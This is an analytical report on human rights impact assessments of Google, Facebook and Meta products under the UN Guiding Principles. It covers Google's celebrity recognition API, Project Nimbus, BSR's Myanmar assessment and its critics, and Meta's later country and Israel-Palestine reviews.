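# Human rights impact assessments of Facebook, Google and Microsoft products under the UN Guiding Principles

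## How a human rights impact assessment works, with Google's celebrity recognition tool as the example

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study of how a product, a market or a business activity affects human rights. Google, Microsoft and Meta, the owner of Facebook, have all hired outside experts to carry out such studies. The experts work from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs), thirty-one principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The UNGPs cover states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to remedy. They are a standard of conduct and create no new obligations in international law.

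### What the UN principles require of a company

Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a company meets its responsibility to respect human rights mainly through due diligence, a continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for its harms to people. Principle 17 outlines the process, and Principles 18 to 21 describe the steps. The company assesses its actual and possible impacts, with help from human rights experts and in consultation with the people it may affect, known as rightsholders (18). It gives someone the authority and budget to act on the findings (19), tracks whether the action works (20), and publishes enough for outsiders to judge its response (21). Companies whose operations risk severe harm to people should report formally. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) carries out the first of these steps and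 informs the rest. The company should start it early, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk, and repeat it before major decisions and as conditions change.

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should begin with the most severe (Principle 24). Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether anyone can put it right. Some assessors add likelihood, as *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) does in a framework for testing AI models. The ranking compares the company's impacts only with each other, so even a fairly harmless product has a "most severe" risk.

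The action the company must then take depends on how it is involved in the harm (Principles 13 and 19). If its own conduct causes the harm, it must stop that conduct. If it contributes to a harm that someone else does, it must end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's conduct, to reduce the remaining harm. If it has not contributed but a customer or partner does harm through its product, it is directly linked to the harm. It should still use its leverage and try to gain more, and if that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

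Under Principle 22, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should provide remedy or cooperate in providing it, for example through an apology, restitution or compensation. A company that is only directly linked to the harm may help, but the UNGPs do not require it to provide remedy itself. This distinction matters a great deal for technology companies because harm from digital products arises mostly in their use, as the UN human rights office observed in an April 2022 report to the Human Rights Council.

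The same office runs the B-Tech Project, begun in 2019, on how the UNGPs apply to technology companies. According to OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a company can contribute to harm that a third party does with its product, and its decisions about design, promotion, licensing and sales all bear on whether it has done so. In 2017 John Ruggie, the Harvard scholar who drafted the UNGPs, named three factors that distinguish contribution from linkage: how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known of it, and how good its preventive steps were. On these factors, a company that learns of abuse and does nothing can move from linkage to contribution even if its product stays the same.

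### BSR and its terms of work

Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) is a non-profit business network and consultancy that companies hire to carry out assessments, as Facebook did for Myanmar in 2018. Its income comes largely from consulting, which brought in about $19.5 million in 2025, compared with about $9.2 million from membership dues, according to its accounts. Dues rise with a member's revenue, to $47,000 a year for the largest companies.

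In a typical assessment, the company commissions and pays for the work, and BSR keeps editorial control of the text. This control protects the wording, but it does not determine which products are assessed, what data the assessor sees or how much the public can read. The Google cases show that these decisions can matter more than who controls the text.

### The celebrity recognition assessment

In 2019 Google was developing an application programming interface (API), a service that other companies' software can call, to recognize celebrities in video. A studio or broadcaster could run its archive through the tool to find the scenes in which a given actor appears. Google would supply the database of faces, drawn from licensed images. The tool has an ordinary commercial use, since tagging video by hand is slow and untagged video is hard to search. But others could use the same face recognition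 capability to track people, or to find and suppress footage of them.

Google hired BSR while the product was in development. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) is a four-page executive summary of that work. BSR worked with the product team and the staff who apply Google's AI Principles, the company's public rules for its AI work. BSR looked at privacy, security, free expression, discrimination and the rights of children.

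The assessment's least obvious finding is that celebrities can be vulnerable. Fame exposes them to more harassment and hate speech than most private people face, especially when combined with their race, sexuality, religion or politics. Performers may also have signed away the use of their image without understanding the terms or having the power to refuse them. Labelled images could help someone make misleading or inciting content about celebrities. BSR also expected governments to ask media companies to cut footage of politically active celebrities, or to provide data on where a person had been, once they learned that the companies could find named people in their archives.

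The table pairs the risks and recommendations, which the summary lists separately, and adds the safeguards Google announced on launch day, 30 October 2019 (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019, *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*).

| Risk | BSR's recommendation | Google's intention, in BSR's summary | At launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed meaning of "celebrity"; the database could take in children or people who never sought fame | Include only people who actively and deliberately sought a public role | Only people whose main profession involves voluntary media attention | A fixed list of actors and athletes; customers cannot add anyone |
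| People in the database against their will | An opt-out | An opt-out policy | A request form in the product's documentation |
| News, user-made video and CCTV carry more risk than feature films | Special terms of service limiting the content | Only professionally filmed media that the customer owns or has consent to use | Only professionally produced video, under expanded terms |
| Customers could misuse the tool | Approve customers before selling to them | Only entertainment, media and sports companies with an allowable use; a cross-functional team oversees approval | Manual review of each customer and use case |
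| Google sees little of what customers do | Regular product feedback, talks with customers about misuse, guidance and training | None stated | None stated |

On its face this is a good record. Google took up four substantial recommendations, and the wording changed from "intends to" in the summary to "we have implemented" by launch. Barnes and Schwartz credit BSR with an essential role in shaping the tool and its policies. The case for assessing early rests on outcomes like this one, because a team can still decide who goes into the database before launch, but afterwards it would have to take features away from paying customers. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) presents the project as an example for other companies, though all three were BSR staff praising a client for hiring them. Their article also describes the risk profile as "significantly lower",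 where the summary had only "lower", and neither text gives a measure.

The safeguards differ a good deal in strength. The fixed list is probably the strongest, because it works whatever the customer intends. A broadcaster, for example, cannot load photographs of protesters and search for them. The list does not appear among BSR's published recommendations, so the idea may have been Google's own. Customer review screens out bad buyers at the point of sale. The limit to professionally filmed media depends on customers keeping their word, and BSR acknowledged that Google would find this hard to check because the company has "limited insight" into how customers use the API. BSR recommended feedback sessions, guidance and training to address this, and these are the recommendations to which the summary records no reply from Google.

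Some of the risks that BSR raised would remain even with its proposed remedies. BSR defined informed consent as the ability to take part in a decision and understand it. An opt-out does not meet that definition because it helps only people who know the database exists and find the form. A rule limiting the database to voluntary, professional performers also does not clearly exclude child actors, although Google mentioned further criteria that it did not list.

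BSR warned in its summary that such a tool might recognise some groups more accurately than others, for instance by race. It could not say how large this discrimination risk was because it did not review performance data, which went through a separate process at Google. Neither the summary nor the launch post gives error rates.

The four-page summary omits several other things that a reader of the UNGPs would look for. BSR wrote that its method included consulting potentially affected people, but not whom it consulted or whether any were celebrities. It did not rank the risks by scale, scope and remediability in the summary. Nor did it state whether Google would cause, contribute to or be directly linked to the harms described, so it is unclear who owes remedy. BSR presumed that celebrities would find it easier to complain to the media company than to Google, and recommended that media companies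 set up the complaint procedures. This is practical, but it leaves an injured person dependent on Google's customers, whom the assessment did not bind. The full assessment may well cover all of this, but Google published only the summary, whereas Facebook had released BSR's Myanmar report at length the year before.

Neither company document commits Google to a public follow-up, and no later check of the safeguards appears to have been published. Principle 20 calls on companies to track how well their responses to human rights impacts work. Without published results, outsiders know what Google promised and what it said it had built by October 2019, but not whether a customer ever broke the terms or a celebrity ever used the form. This gap is common in the industry. The 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council found too little public detail on technology companies' due diligence to judge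 whether it worked.

BSR also acknowledged that other companies were selling similar tools, so a customer that Google turned away could go to one of them. An assessment of one company's product cannot set rules for the whole industry, and BSR called for industry standards and possibly regulation.

### Project Nimbus, the advice Google did not publish

About a year after the celebrity assessment, Google consulted BSR on a much harder case, Project Nimbus. This is a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. Google announced in May 2021 that it had won the contract together with Amazon. BSR's advice is known only through Google's internal documents, which reporters obtained years later.

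The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* (December 2024) reports that BSR recommended that Google withhold its AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers. BSR also recommended writing Google's AI Principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance. Because it expected Google to have little understanding of what its Israeli customers were doing, BSR advised due diligence on how they used the services. These recommendations resemble those for the celebrity recognition tool, which were also to restrict who could buy it and how they could use it, and then to check how it was used.

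Google had withheld AI from sensitive customers in other countries but did not do so in Israel under Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. The government did not accept the AI Principles as part of the contract. *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (The Intercept, 2025) describes internal files from before the bid, in which Google was warned that it would have "very limited visibility" into the use of its software and could not restrict which services and information the defence ministry and the security agency moved to the cloud. According to a second internal report, written after Google won the contract, Israel could extend it up to 23 years, and Google would have little ability to withdraw.

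Google gave up what the UNGPs call leverage before it had a customer. The commentary to Principle 17 warns about contracts for this reason, and ending the relationship, the last resort under Principle 19, requires that the company be able to leave. The contract also does not look "crucial" under Principle 19, which uses the term for a product or service that is essential to the business and has no reasonable alternative source. Google expected about $1.26 billion over seven years, which is well under 0.1% of its 2021 sales per year. The potential benefit was better standing with military and intelligence customers, and the defence ministry was the deal's largest expected source of revenue, at $525 million.

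Accounts conflict on whether Google can cut off an abusive customer. The New York Times found that Google's documents give the company a right to suspend customers who break its terms of service or acceptable use policy. Davies and Abraham's Guardian investigation, *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret 'wink' to sidestep legal orders* (2025), drew on leaked Israeli finance ministry papers, including the final contract. According to a summary by the fact-checking site Misbar (2025), it found that Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products even when it breaks their terms. The Guardian's evidence is closer to the binding text. It also fits what a finance ministry lawyer told reporters shortly after the contract was awarded, which was that the tender requirements did not let the companies terminate service. Google's second report also concluded that any conflict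 between its terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the customer's favor. If Google has a right to suspend service, it is probably weak. Microsoft, under different contracts, did disable services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026).

Google says that Nimbus serves ministries on its ordinary commercial cloud and that they accept its terms and acceptable use policy. It also says the contract is not meant for secret or especially sensitive work, or for military work related to weapons or intelligence. Internal papers seen by The Intercept do put classified work under a separate contract, but they include unclassified work for the defence ministry and the Shin Bet security service in Nimbus. Internally, Google read the acceptable use policy as aimed mainly at things like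 viruses and illegal images, which a government was unlikely to post.

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who reviewed parts of the first report, told The Intercept that a company which accepts in advance that it cannot screen for abuse is acting against the whole idea of due diligence. That may be slightly too strong, since Google did commission an assessment, and at the right time. But Google had a written account of the risk before it signed the Nimbus contract, and knowledge is one of Ruggie's three factors. If Israeli agencies have used Nimbus to commit abuses, Google would have difficulty arguing that it was merely linked to them. The leaked documents, most of which predate the war in Gaza, do not establish whether the agencies have done so.

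In the Nimbus deal, BSR seems to have stayed independent of the client paying it. The New York Times describes BSR as Google's primary human rights consultancy, yet it advised Google to withhold a product from what would become the deal's biggest customer. But BSR had no power over the decision, and the public did not know of its advice. Three years after the signing, EFF (2024), the American digital rights group, was still asking Google what due diligence it had done. Principle 21 expects the fullest reporting where the risk of severe harm is greatest, though it allows for commercial confidentiality. Google published a summary of the celebrity recognition assessment but nothing about Nimbus's military customer in an occupied territory.

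### Google's current practice

Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights about the company's current approach. The uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), is dated Wednesday 21 January 2025, but the year must be 2026. In 2026, 21 January fell on a Wednesday, and committee members discussed the resignation of the West Midlands chief constable, which had happened the week before, in January 2026.

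Walden told the committee that the UNGPs are the foundation of Google's human rights work and that her team judges risks by scope, scale and remediability. She said the rights most often at stake in AI are free expression, privacy and non-discrimination. Her team advises product staff and carries out or oversees due diligence. Executives review risks before a launch, and Google monitors products afterwards. As described, this process covers more of the UNGP cycle than the celebrity case did, since it includes monitoring after launch.

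Walden was less definite when asked who should answer for false or manipulative output. She said responsibility should vary with each actor's relation to the harm, and that it seemed unreasonable to blame the developer when a user writes the prompts and spreads the result. This resembles the UNGPs' distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it, with the developer only linked and so not responsible for remedy. The committee did not ask about Nimbus. Walden cited model cards (short technical descriptions of AI models), a transparency report on responsible AI and papers on longer-term risks as evidence of openness, but did not cite a published human rights assessment of any Google product.

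## Facebook in Myanmar: BSR's 2018 assessment, its critics and what followed

Facebook released the full text of BSR's Myanmar assessment on 5 November 2018. Readers can therefore follow BSR's reasoning and compare it with critics' accounts of its findings, which they cannot do with Google's four-page summary. The harm was also much more severe. In 2017, Myanmar's security forces had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, after a long campaign of hatred against them that ran partly on Facebook.

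### Facebook's rise and the violence of 2017

In 2009 fewer than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet. By 2018 about 20 million were online, and about as many used Facebook, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Most phones came with the app preloaded, and many people relied on it as their main source of information. Facebook had no staff or office in the country.

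Local civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes a viral post from July 2014 that falsely blamed two Muslim men for a rape in Mandalay and set off deadly riots. Facebook then had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. The company supported a local campaign by issuing stickers that users could post in reply to hate speech. Amnesty cites an activist who had helped promote the campaign as saying that Facebook's algorithms counted the stickers as signs of enjoyment and made the hateful posts more visible. Latonero and Agarwal's *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (2021) adds that activists travelled to Facebook's California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017, and compared what was happening on the platform to the radio broadcasts that incited killing in Rwanda.

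The violence in Rakhine State began in August 2017. A year later, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded that there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide, and left the verdict to a court. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective", though it said the response had improved in recent months. It did not determine how far posts had led to violence, but called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar.

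### How BSR carried out the study

BSR began its assessment in May 2018, before the UN mission published its findings in August. Latonero and Agarwal write instead that Facebook commissioned the study after UN investigators had found genocide. BSR finished the assessment in September. Facebook paid for it, but BSR kept editorial control.

BSR reviewed documents, interviewed Facebook employees and consulted about 60 people who might be affected by the platform or who knew the situation. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, once for dialogues that Facebook managed and once independently. Facebook commented on the draft, and the published text does not show what changed as a result. BSR kept its interviewees' names confidential for their safety and listed only the kinds of people it met, including human rights defenders, government representatives and foreign investors. Readers therefore cannot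 tell whether any were Rohingya, and BSR mentions no visit to the camps in Bangladesh.

BSR stated that the study was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission on human rights violations. It also excluded from the study's scope any conclusion about how completely or effectively Facebook carried out its policies. That is a serious limit, because the interviewees complained mostly about enforcement. They told BSR that the Community Standards, Facebook's rules on content, were largely sound but that the company did not enforce them well enough.

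### The security findings

BSR named seven priority areas: security, privacy, free expression, children's rights, non-discrimination, standard of living and access to culture. It covered incitement to violence under security, which it assessed on six factors.

| Factor | BSR's judgement on security |
|---|---|
| Scope | A subset of Facebook's 20 million users, especially women, minorities, human rights defenders and activists, but still a large number |
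| Scale | Severe, since incitement puts lives at risk |
| Remediability | Facebook can remove a post promptly, but someone may already have suffered injury, and others can repost it |
| Likelihood | High over the next five years; such harm had already happened and was continuing, and the 2020 election would raise the risk |
| Attribution | Facebook is directly linked through its users' actions, and does not cause or contribute to the risks |
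| Leverage | Some, through enforcement by people and software and through teaching digital literacy, but "significantly curtailed" by local history, politics and conflict |

BSR's entry on the scope of the security risks is too narrow. BSR wrote that these risks affect only some of Facebook's users, but mobs and soldiers can also kill people who have never had an account.

The finding on attribution follows largely from how BSR described the risks. In its main entries on content, BSR described the risk that a user may post something harmful and Facebook may fail to find and remove it. On that description, Facebook at worst fails to stop harm done by a user. BSR did not list the risk that News Feed, the ranked stream of posts each user sees, would show an inciting post to more people because it drew comments. Showing the post to more people would have been Facebook's own conduct, so listing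 that risk would have directly raised the question of whether Facebook contributed to the harm.

BSR also did not apply Ruggie's three factors for distinguishing contribution from linkage, though its assessment contains evidence on two of them. On knowledge, BSR acknowledges that civil society had been raising concerns since 2012. On the quality of prevention, it reports that many interviewees, and Facebook itself, thought earlier efforts had fallen short.

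The finding of linkage also meant that Facebook owed no remedy under the UNGPs. BSR said explicitly that it was not recommending that Facebook itself provide access to remedy, and asked the company only to raise awareness of any remedies victims might get elsewhere.

### The recommendations and Facebook's response

*An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) gave Facebook's response to BSR's five groups of recommendations. The table lists the main recommendations alongside the steps Facebook reported then or took later.

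| Group | Main recommendations | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A stand-alone human rights policy, clear internal accountability, public updates, assessments in other high-risk countries | Adopted a policy in March 2021; commissioned other country assessments and began annual reports |
| Enforcement of content rules | A team that knows Myanmar, stricter treatment of misinformation that could lead to violence, better automated detection, research on how hate speech spreads | Hired 99 Burmese-language reviewers by November 2018; began removing such misinformation; studied the spread of harmful content with partners |
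| Engagement and transparency | Enforcement data for Myanmar, regular public briefings, evidence for international investigators | Published some hate speech figures; had begun giving data to UN investigators by August 2020 |
| Systemwide change | Advocacy for legal reform, a move to the standard encoding for Burmese text, digital literacy, counter-speech | Stopped offering new users the old encoding for its interface; supported a digital literacy pilot through libraries |
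| Future risks and opportunities | A plan for the 2020 election, preparation for wider use of WhatsApp, new services for the digital economy | Ran a plan for the 2018 by-elections and said its Myanmar team would prepare for 2020 |

Facebook acted on at least part of every group of BSR's recommendations, and some of the work was under way before BSR reported. BSR had asked for a commitment covering all internationally recognised rights, but Warofka described this as a request for a content moderation policy, which Facebook was "looking into". The company did not adopt a general human rights policy until 28 months later.

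The data on hate speech were more limited than BSR had wanted. It had asked for the same measures that Facebook publishes globally, including prevalence, meaning how much hate speech users see. Warofka reported that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and had found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. Detection had improved, but the percentage covers only the content that Facebook acted on, not what it missed. An internal document from July 2019, which Amnesty International quotes, estimated that the company acted against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform.

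BSR favoured eventually placing a few of the reviewers' colleagues in Myanmar, but advised waiting because the military might retaliate against local staff. Facebook had banned 20 individuals and organisations in August 2018, including the army chief, Min Aung Hlaing. BSR also urged the company to plan for several political futures, including one in which the military sought more power. Min Aung Hlaing seized power in February 2021.

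Warofka's summary of the report is unreliable because it overstates both BSR's criticism of Facebook and its approval. He wrote that BSR had concluded that Facebook was not doing enough before 2018, but BSR was reporting the view of interviewees and of Facebook. He also wrote that BSR acknowledged that the company was now taking "the right corrective actions". BSR welcomed several of the new measures but declined to judge whether they worked.

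### The criticisms, checked against BSR's text

Latonero and Agarwal, a technology researcher and a human rights lawyer writing for Harvard's Carr Center, mainly object that BSR did not discuss how News Feed ranking affects human rights and that it left out the long persecution of the Rohingya.

BSR's critics are largely right about ranking. BSR treated it as a tool that Facebook could use against hate speech, and never asked whether it had helped to spread hate speech. The assessment described News Feed in one sentence as "algorithmically ranked" and noted that Facebook gave misinformation less prominence there. BSR did understand that a product's design affects how far a message travels, because it suggested limiting how often WhatsApp users can forward a message. It also recommended that Facebook use its own data to research how hate speech spreads and act on the results, which might have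 exposed the problem.

Later evidence shows what such an inquiry could have found. Amnesty International cites an internal document of November 2020 about a video by U Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had already acted against when BSR reported. The company found that 70% of the video's views had come through "chaining", in which its algorithms lead viewers from one video to another. Its recommendation system was therefore still promoting Wirathu after the company had removed his account. Facebook then switched chaining off in Myanmar as an emergency measure.

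Latonero and Agarwal slightly overstate their case when they say that none of Facebook's changes after the report reflected a re-examination of its AI systems. Warofka announced that Facebook would reduce the distribution of "spammy or sensational" posts from Myanmar, and of violent posts while reviewers looked at them. Both changes affect how far posts spread, but neither addressed whether a system that rewards engagement had favoured such posts.

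The second criticism is also mostly right. BSR mentioned the Rohingya only twice in passing, once as a minority without citizenship and once as a target of hatred on Facebook. The section on non-discrimination does not name them, and BSR referred readers to other reports for the wider human rights situation. E-commerce, however, has its own table. That balance is hard to defend in an assessment of Myanmar in 2018, because the UNGPs tell companies to begin with the most severe harm.

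The critics disagree about what BSR found on Facebook's responsibility. Latonero and Agarwal wrongly say it found that Facebook had not caused or contributed to any harm in Myanmar. BSR did find that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it removes lawful posts by mistake. Oddly, it attributed harm to Facebook for taking down too much, but not for leaving up or promoting incitement. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, claims instead that BSR ignored direct linkage altogether. But BSR states in each of its tables on security, privacy, non-discrimination and children's rights that Facebook is linked to the harm.

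A stronger point in the same post is that BSR never assessed past harm. Opinio Juris notes that under Principle 18 companies should "identify and assess" their impacts, whereas BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. The difference is more than wording, because BSR's tables cover adverse impact that "might happen in the future", and BSR used past events mainly to estimate how likely a repeat was. Its finding of linkage therefore concerns future risks. BSR did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to the violence of 2017, so the report does not clear the company.

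On the day the assessment was published, Dunstan Allison-Hope wrote in BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* that international bodies, civil society and the media had already documented the problems. BSR did not want to repeat that work, so it asked what would protect people in future. The argument has some force, since BSR had five months and the UN mission had covered the atrocities in depth. It is weaker on Facebook's own part in them, because the public did not yet know how the platform had distributed the posts, and BSR had access to the company's staff. The UNGPs also treat actual harm separately, because a company must remedy harm it has already helped to cause.

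Ten days after the assessment was published, Ruggie (2018), in *Facebook in the Rest of the World*, addressed the question that BSR had left open. He argued that a company may unwittingly get even a grave case wrong once or twice, but that if it persistently refuses to make substantial changes to reduce its role in others' violence, the finding of contribution becomes "inescapable". He pointed to credible warnings that Facebook had failed to act on in Myanmar and other countries, including Sri Lanka and the Philippines. He welcomed the new steps but said that much would have to change, beginning with the business model.

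### Latonero and Agarwal's conditions for assessing AI

Latonero and Agarwal use the Myanmar case to derive conditions for assessing any AI system. The first is that a company should study the human rights situation in a market before entering it, so that it has a baseline for measuring later effects. It should then repeat the assessment through design, deployment and use, because models and their data keep changing. BSR assessed Facebook's impact in Myanmar only once, after the worst had happened. Latonero and Agarwal argue that any study before entry would have revealed the treatment of the Rohingya and the laws used to silence critics, and given Facebook grounds to adapt its product or stay out.

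They also want computer scientists and social scientists on the team alongside human rights experts. Without them, an assessor may not see how an algorithm contributes to a harm and cannot propose changes to it. The team should examine how technical performance and the business model affect the most serious human rights risks. It should also test for discrimination against people who belong to more than one group, as well as against single groups. A 2018 study of commercial software that classified faces by gender found that error rates were highest for women with darker skin. Developers should document their data and design choices so that assessors can inspect them, and governments should consider making due diligence compulsory.

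They argue that an assessor does not need to prove exactly what an algorithm caused, because the UNGPs also recognise contribution and linkage. This is a useful answer to the objection that such systems are too opaque to assess. But they say the threshold for showing an algorithm's impact depends on context, so they do not settle how much amplification turns linkage into contribution.

### Amnesty's finding and the claims for remedy

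Amnesty International concluded in September 2022 that Meta (formerly Facebook, Inc.) "substantially contributed" to the harm the Rohingya suffered and owes them remedy. Amnesty applied the factors that BSR had left out, citing BSR's own 2021 white paper on remedy.

Amnesty argued that Facebook enabled the harm because its algorithms promoted inflammatory posts to the people most likely to respond, and that it encouraged the harm through a scheme, introduced in Myanmar in 2016, that paid publishers for engaging articles. Amnesty also argued that Facebook had reason to know of the danger from local warnings and from its own research, which found in 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism, and that it took only minor preventive steps before the violence.

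The case for contribution is strongest on knowledge and prevention, because Meta received specific warnings over five years and took very little action. It is less complete on amplification. In the chapter where Amnesty assigns responsibility, the only measurement from Myanmar is the Wirathu video of 2020, three years after the violence. Meta is best placed to know how much its algorithms promoted anti-Rohingya posts in 2017. Amnesty asked what the company had done before 2017 to prevent such amplification, and whether it had carried out due diligence in Myanmar. Meta replied that its investments since then had been "significant", and that it could not discuss the earlier period because of litigation. Even so, Ruggie's factors do not require a measured share of the violence, and the evidence for contribution looks considerably better than the evidence for mere linkage.

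By then, the Rohingya had asked Meta directly for remedy. In July 2020, seven youth groups in the Bangladesh camps wrote to its director of human rights to ask what had become of the promises the company made after BSR's report and to raise the possibility of remedy. After a call with the company, they proposed that it fund a $1 million education project, but Meta refused. Under the UN Guiding Principles, Meta owed the refugees remedy if Facebook contributed to the violence, but funding the project would have been charity if Facebook was only linked to it.

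In December 2021 Rohingya claimants began parallel civil cases in the United Kingdom and the United States, seeking $150 billion. The British claim alleges that Facebook's algorithms amplified hate speech against the Rohingya. Amnesty International's report also cites a complaint that refugees brought against Meta under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Meta had provided no effective remedy at the time of the report.

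Facebook has done more to help prosecute the military. It preserved data from the accounts and pages it removed in 2018, and in August 2020 it updated Warofka's post to say that it had begun supplying data to the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, as BSR had recommended. But this cooperation had limits. In October 2021 The Gambia, which is suing Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, criticized Facebook's stance on releasing records. Amnesty International describes The Gambia as having accused the company of withholding evidence.

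## Meta's later assessments and annual human rights reports

In 2018 Facebook commissioned three more country assessments, for Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia. It released them on 12 May 2020, but only as executive summaries.

### Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia

Article One, a human rights consultancy, assessed Facebook's human rights impact in Sri Lanka and Indonesia during 2018, and BSR did the same for Cambodia in late 2018 and early 2019. According to *An Update on Facebook’s Human Rights Work in Asia* (Sissons and Warofka, 2020), Facebook paid for all three assessments and the assessors kept editorial control. Article One interviewed 35 organisations in Indonesia and 29 in Sri Lanka, where it also held focus groups with 150 people. BSR interviewed 35 rightsholders and other stakeholders in Cambodia.

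Article One found that Facebook had contributed to spreading rumours and hate speech in Sri Lanka, which may have led to violence. Most of the people it consulted still defended the platform's value to the country, according to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Assessing the human rights impact of the Facebook platform in Sri Lanka*. Facebook apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted", according to the centre's *Sri Lanka* (2020). Although Facebook also blamed "misuse of our platform", its apology was a form of remedy and came closer to accepting a part in the violence than BSR's finding of linkage had required in Myanmar.

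The new assessments also covered how posts spread, a subject BSR had largely omitted from its Myanmar assessment. The assessors recommended changing the platform's design to slow abusive content and being more open about how News Feed ranks posts. In Sri Lanka, Facebook began to reduce the distribution of frequently reshared messages.

For Cambodia, BSR made 22 recommendations on enforcing the content rules, protecting civic space, engaging with local groups, promoting systemwide change and preparing for future risks. Five of the recommendations covered topics that matter in every country, such as children's rights and advertising. BSR (2020) ranked both actual and potential harms by severity, whereas its Myanmar tables had covered only potential harms. Facebook responded by hiring more Khmer-speaking reviewers and starting work on a programme for human rights defenders. Because the Cambodian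 government watches internet use closely, the company also encouraged people to secure their accounts with authenticator apps instead of text messages.

BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020) described publishing summaries as "a good balance" between disclosure, the safety of interviewees and commercial confidentiality. Safety is a serious reason to publish only a summary in a country that arrests people for their posts. But in its Myanmar assessment, BSR protected its sources by withholding their names, and Facebook could still publish that report at length.

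### India

The public has seen even less of the India assessment. Meta commissioned it from the law firm Foley Hoag after rights groups had warned for years that anti-Muslim hate speech was raising tensions in India. In January 2022, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other groups accused Meta of stalling and demanded the full text. Meta published a summary that July in its first annual human rights report, which covered 2020 and 2021, according to Arab News' *Facebook-owner Meta releases first human rights report* (2022).

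Meta wrote the summary itself. According to Dawn, Meta said that Foley Hoag had noted the potential for "salient human rights risks" on its platforms, including advocacy of hatred. Foley Hoag had not examined accusations that Meta's moderation in India was biased, one of the main complaints against the company. A representative of India Civil Watch International, who had taken part in the assessment and organised the January letter, saw the summary as an attempt to whitewash the findings. Human Rights Watch called it selective. Meta cited security among its reasons for the format. It said it was studying the recommendations but did not commit to carrying them out.

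The objections are well founded. The public has only Meta's paraphrase of the India assessment, whereas the assessors for Sri Lanka and Cambodia wrote the published summaries themselves and had editorial control over them. Meta described its follow-up in the annual report for 2022, but its index of human rights reports lists separate progress updates only for the Philippines and for Israel and Palestine.

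### The May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine

In May 2021 protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into riots, Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli air strikes on Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about antisemitic posts, incitement on all sides and restrictions on Palestinian speech. That September the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that rules independently on the company's content decisions, called for an outside review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias.

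Meta hired BSR the same month and published the results in September 2022. It ordered "rapid" due diligence instead of a full impact assessment, and the review covered only the events of May 2021. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, examined individual cases and analysed internal data on moderation in both languages. The public text contains almost no figures because BSR judged the data too weak to disclose in detail. Meta also had no estimate of how much content in Israel and Palestine broke its rules, so BSR could not say what the right removal rate would have been.

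BSR found that, in both Arabic and Hebrew, Meta wrongly removed some posts and left up others that broke its rules. It wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, even after BSR adjusted for the number of speakers. Failure to remove violating posts was more of a problem in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier, software that flags likely violations, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. Meta also wrongly removed Israeli posts and left up praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis.

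BSR attributed the wrongful removals partly to language problems. The Arabic classifiers probably worked less well on the Palestinian dialect, and posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand it. Caseloads also rose as much as tenfold on peak days. In one case, a worker at an outsourcing company copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added #AlAqsa to a block list. This hid the hashtag from search results, although Instagram and Facebook users were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

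BSR found several instances of unintentional bias, where neutral-looking rules affected Palestinians and Arabic speakers more, but no sign that Meta or its employees had set out to favour or harm any group. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations carries heavy penalties and draws on US terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. The policy made no exception for praise of Hamas's work governing Gaza. Civil society groups told BSR that Meta had left some violent Israeli extremist groups off its own list.

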